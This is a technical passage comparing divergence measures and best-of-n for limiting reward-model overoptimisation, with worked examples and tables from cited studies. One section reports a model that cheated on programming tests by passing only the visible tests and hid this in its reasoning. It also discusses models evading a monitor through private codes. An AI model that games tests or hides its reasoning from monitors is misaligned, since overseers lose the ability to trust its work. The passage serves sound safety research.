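The table has no separate row for divergence between the states an agent visits. Each case involves a single response, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that for single-turn chatbots this divergence is equivalent to comparing responses directly.

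The proxy reward and the n that matches the win rate both treat equal pressure as equal proxy gain. The proxy reward is the natural choice when both methods use the same reward model, and the matched n is better when they use different ones. Neither measure responds to drift or to the loss of the correlation, so they give no information about unrelated behaviour.

The largest density ratio is the right measure for matching methods on the chance of a rare bad output, because it limits how much more likely any response can become. Chi-squared gives a looser limit. Like KL, it also responds to changes in unrelated behaviour, but so steeply that a moderate drift produces a value in the hundreds of millions. KL is the better measure of changes in unrelated behaviour, and the one with experimental support on forgetting. For agents, the states visited may be more informative than KL or chi-squared.

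No row in the table measures equal loss of gold reward. Proxy gain is the same whether the shift ruins the correlation or keeps it. KL and chi-squared are higher for the harmful shift, but an irrelevant change of the right size would raise them just as much.

### Chi-squared on the rare exploit

When a policy raises an event from probability $p$ to $q$ and changes nothing else, chi-squared is

$$\frac{q^2}{p}+\frac{(1-q)^2}{1-p}-1.$$

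When $p$ is one in a million and $q$ is 1%, the first term is $0.0001/0.000001=100$ and the other terms nearly cancel. Both measures weight the exploit by its 1% frequency in the responses, but KL multiplies that by the log of the density ratio, 9.2, and chi-squared multiplies it by the ratio itself, 10,000.

Best-of-n without ties has a chi-squared divergence of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$. The exploit is therefore equivalent to roughly best-of-200 by chi-squared, but to less than best-of-2 by KL. Best-of-200 would return the overrated sentence only 0.02% of the time, so failure rates can differ fiftyfold even at equal chi-squared.

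Chi-squared also limits the change in any quantity's average to at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the quantity's standard deviation under the base policy. The always-passing policy has a chi-squared of 1 and a KL of 0.69 nats. For a one-in-a-million event, a chi-squared budget of 1 allows a probability of at most 0.1%, while a KL budget of 0.69 nats allows 6.8%. Guaranteeing that the event stays below ten in a million would require a chi-squared budget of about 0.00008. Best-of-10 gives the same guarantee with a chi-squared of 4.3, because it can't raise the probability of any event more than tenfold.

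The same limit largely rules out the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found with heavy-tailed rewards, but only if the reward has finite variance. In the power-law example with $P_0(r>t)=t^{-3}$, raising the threshold from 100 to a million brings the KL divergence close to zero without reducing the gain in reward, but it raises chi-squared from 10,000 to 100 million. With a tail of $t^{-1.5}$, which has infinite variance, the same construction makes chi-squared tend to zero as well, and only the largest density ratio still grows.

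Each measure also has its own most efficient policy, meaning the one with the highest proxy reward for a given value of the measure. For KL it is the tilted policy, whose density ratio grows exponentially with the reward. For chi-squared the ratio grows linearly and stops at zero:

$$\rho(y)=\max\left\{\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For a cap on the ratio it is the quantiliser, whose ratio jumps from 0 to $M$.

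The differences are large in Lawrence Chan's example of one adversarial sentence among a million ordinary ones. Suppose we want the ordinary sentences to average 60 instead of 50:

| What the policy economises on | Chance of the adversarial sentence |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | practically 100% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.12% |
| Largest density ratio | 0.0001% |

Here, a chi-squared penalty allows some useful optimisation, unlike a KL penalty, but a cap on the density ratio is far safer than either.

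Chi-squared divergence doesn't measure the direction of a change any better than KL does. In Wahi's example with three equally likely outputs, one policy moves away from the overrated output and another moves slightly towards it. Their chi-squared divergences are 0.61 and 0.03, so, as with KL, the policy that exploits the proxy less looks more heavily optimised. Their average proxy rewards are 0.15 and 0.40, which ranks them correctly.

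### Why best-of-n fails when n is large

The case for chi-squared in selection methods comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which asks how much gold reward a method must lose because its reward model is imperfect. It compares the method with some better policy $\pi^*$ and assumes that the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses is $\varepsilon^2$. The answer depends on how well the base policy covers the responses of $\pi^*$:

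$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

(The paper defines chi-squared with an extra factor of one half, so its figure for the rare exploit would be 50.) For any method, the shortfall in gold reward is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ in some cases.

Up to constants, with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

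$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of $\pi^*$. The second term grows, because best-of-n can make the reward model's mistakes up to n times as common.

Suppose a reward model is accurate except on one response in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a perfect score, higher than any other response's. The model's mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-100 returns a worthless response 1% of the time, best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-50,000 almost always does. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is the same in all three cases.

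A single number n therefore has to control both how widely the method searches and how much it relies on the reward model. Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ as the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ falls, and the paper proves that best-of-n cannot do better in general. The best possible rate is $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.001, the two rates give 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n matches the optimal rate when the largest density ratio of $\pi^*$ is small, but this ratio can be exponentially larger than $C$.

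The paper's remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty. It draws n responses to estimate $\lambda$, then draws more and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. The penalty strength $\beta$ caps the density ratio at about the highest possible reward divided by $\beta$, however many samples are drawn. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

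Sriraman and Block argue that this makes best-of-n look worse than it is. Developers usually judge answers by comparing pairs, so they care about the win rate and may never observe a gold reward in points. Mean squared error is also an odd requirement for a method that depends only on the order of the scores. They replace it with the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the rate at which the proxy and the gold reward disagree about two random base responses, with disagreements about ties counting half. The shortfall in win rate is then at most about

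$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}+\mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

When n is well chosen, no method that relies on sampling and scoring can improve on best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. A method with a chi-squared penalty can do arbitrarily worse on win rate. Sriraman and Block observe that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than InferenceTimePessimism in the earlier paper's experiments, either giving better quality or needing fewer samples.

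The first term still grows with n, so best-of-n fails when n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw n responses and return a random one from the top $n/M$. As n grows, this approaches a quantiliser with a cap of $M$, and extra samples no longer increase optimisation pressure.

Their results are limited in two ways. If a reward model misjudges one pair in ten, the first term exceeds 1, the largest possible difference in win rate, at around n = 5, unless the unstated constant is small. The win rate also barely reflects rare disasters, since a policy that gives a catastrophic answer 1% of the time loses at most one percentage point. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, because an error confined to rare responses with extreme rewards can greatly affect the average reward but barely affect the win rate.

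### Where an agent spends its time

An agent that takes many steps can end up in very different situations after small changes to its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the states that two policies visit. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s\text{ and }a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

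They then calculate the KL or chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the two policies.

In a hypothetical case, an agent's first step leads to one of two rooms, where it spends the next 99 steps. The base policy chooses the dangerous room 1% of the time and the optimised policy chooses it half the time, but they behave identically afterwards. The KL divergence between their actions averages 0.016 nats per step. Between their distributions over rooms, the KL divergence is about 1.6 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 24.

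Adding up the action divergences would also give 1.6 nats. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between occupancy measures cannot exceed the discounted sum of the action divergences. Its advantage over a total KL budget is that it can ignore changes that don't affect which states the agent visits. For example, the small change of style that adds up to 1,000 nats over a long transcript might not affect which files an agent edits. The measure ignores this change only if the state leaves out style. If the state is the whole transcript and every position counts equally, the divergence is still about 500 nats.

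Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the gold reward. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of $c$ with the gold reward over the states and actions of the base policy. Measuring both gains in standard deviations, they show that

$$\text{gold gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proxy consists of a part proportional to the gold reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Chi-squared limits how far the remainder's average can rise.

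With Gaussian scores and a correlation of 0.8, the theorem guarantees an improvement for tilted policies with a proxy gain of up to about 1.3 standard deviations, or 0.9 nats. At a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed gold gain is 0.27 and the actual gain is 0.8. At a proxy gain of 3.24, the guaranteed gold gain for the harmless shift is −139 standard deviations, which is too low to be useful. The theorem therefore supports mild optimisation but can't be used to distinguish the two shifts in the table.

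To test the idea, they trained policies on flawed proxies in four simulated environments. In the glucose environment, the agent doses insulin for patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on its cost. One policy usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its individual doses were similar to the base policy's, but it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength, where higher is better.

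| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions visited | Chi-squared on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

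For glucose, nearly all of the improvement comes from comparing states instead of actions, and chi-squared adds little, whereas chi-squared makes the larger difference in the tomato game. In the traffic environment, a version that compared states without actions did worse than the action penalty. Developers would also have to choose the penalty strength without seeing the true reward, although chi-squared worked over a wider range of strengths.

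The fifth test used a language model, for which the state and action versions are the same. From a base gold reward of 16.37, chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL reached 16.81. The gap between them is smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27 across runs, so this is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for chatbots.

### Training with a chi-squared budget

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write reasoning that reveals more about what it goes on to do, so that another model could monitor it. They rewarded reasoning that made the final output easier to predict. They also set a hard limit on the chi-squared divergence of the output given the reasoning, to stop the model from inventing a private code in which familiar reasoning leads to unfamiliar actions. A controller raised the penalty on divergence whenever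 the measured value exceeded the limit.

In one experiment, they started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming problems by passing the visible tests but failing the full set, and to hide this in its reasoning. They then trained it with several budgets:

| Chi-squared budget | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating caught by the monitor | False alarms |
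|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 38.2% | 26.6% | 4.3% |
| 0.4 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 20.5% | 30.4% | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| 1.0 | 32.8% | 38.5% | 54.5% | 11.8% |
| No budget | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

A chi-squared budget of 0.4, selected from training data before this evaluation, gave the most correct programs and few false alarms. The results don't change steadily with the budget, and some varied widely across the three to five runs per setting. None of these runs used a KL budget, so they don't show that chi-squared was the reason for the success.

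The chi-squared budget of 0.4, which implies a KL divergence of at most 0.34 nats, limits only changes to the program that follows a given piece of reasoning. The reasoning itself was free to change, and the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. If we ignore the reasoning, a rise that large requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.4, over three times the budget. The original model solved 47.6% of the problems when given the new model's reasoning, so nearly all of the improvement came from the reasoning, which the budget did not limit.

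### What samples cannot show

Anwar and colleagues also had to prevent a few enormous values from dominating their estimate of chi-squared. In their main implementation, they clipped each token's log ratio before adding the log ratios up. The programming runs used the full ratios but excluded any that were invalid or not finite.

Clipping makes training stable, but it removes some of what chi-squared is supposed to detect. Suppose the rare exploit depends on one token with a log ratio of 9.2, and the code clips log ratios at 2. The estimated density ratio falls from 10,000 to 7.4, and the estimated chi-squared falls from 100 to about 0.05, so a controller would measure almost no divergence. Clipping would reduce the estimate less if the exploit were spread over many tokens.

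Even without clipping, the estimate can be far too low. For a Gaussian shift of 10 nats, the typical density ratio is about 22,000 but the average is 490 million. Most of that average comes from responses about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean log ratio, which occur about once in 260,000 samples. An experimenter with a thousand samples would usually get a much smaller figure, with no warning that it was wrong. Estimating the largest density ratio is even harder, because the largest value in a sample is only a lower bound. Best-of-n and quantilisers limit the ratio to a known maximum by construction, but trained models have no such limit.

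Nobody can write down the density ratio for state visits in a realistic environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the states visited by the two policies and use its output as an estimate of the log ratio. Their chi-squared penalty uses the exponential of this output, so an error of 1 in the estimate changes the penalty by a factor of 2.7.

Matching n avoids density ratios, but it is limited by how many samples we can draw in practice. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, which for Gaussian rewards corresponds to a gain of about 4.3 standard deviations. A trained policy that gained six standard deviations would match roughly best-of-580-million, which is too many samples to draw. If a policy's responses score above all 60,000 base samples, the matching n could be a hundred thousand or $10^{40}$, depending on what we assume about the reward distribution above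 the highest sample.
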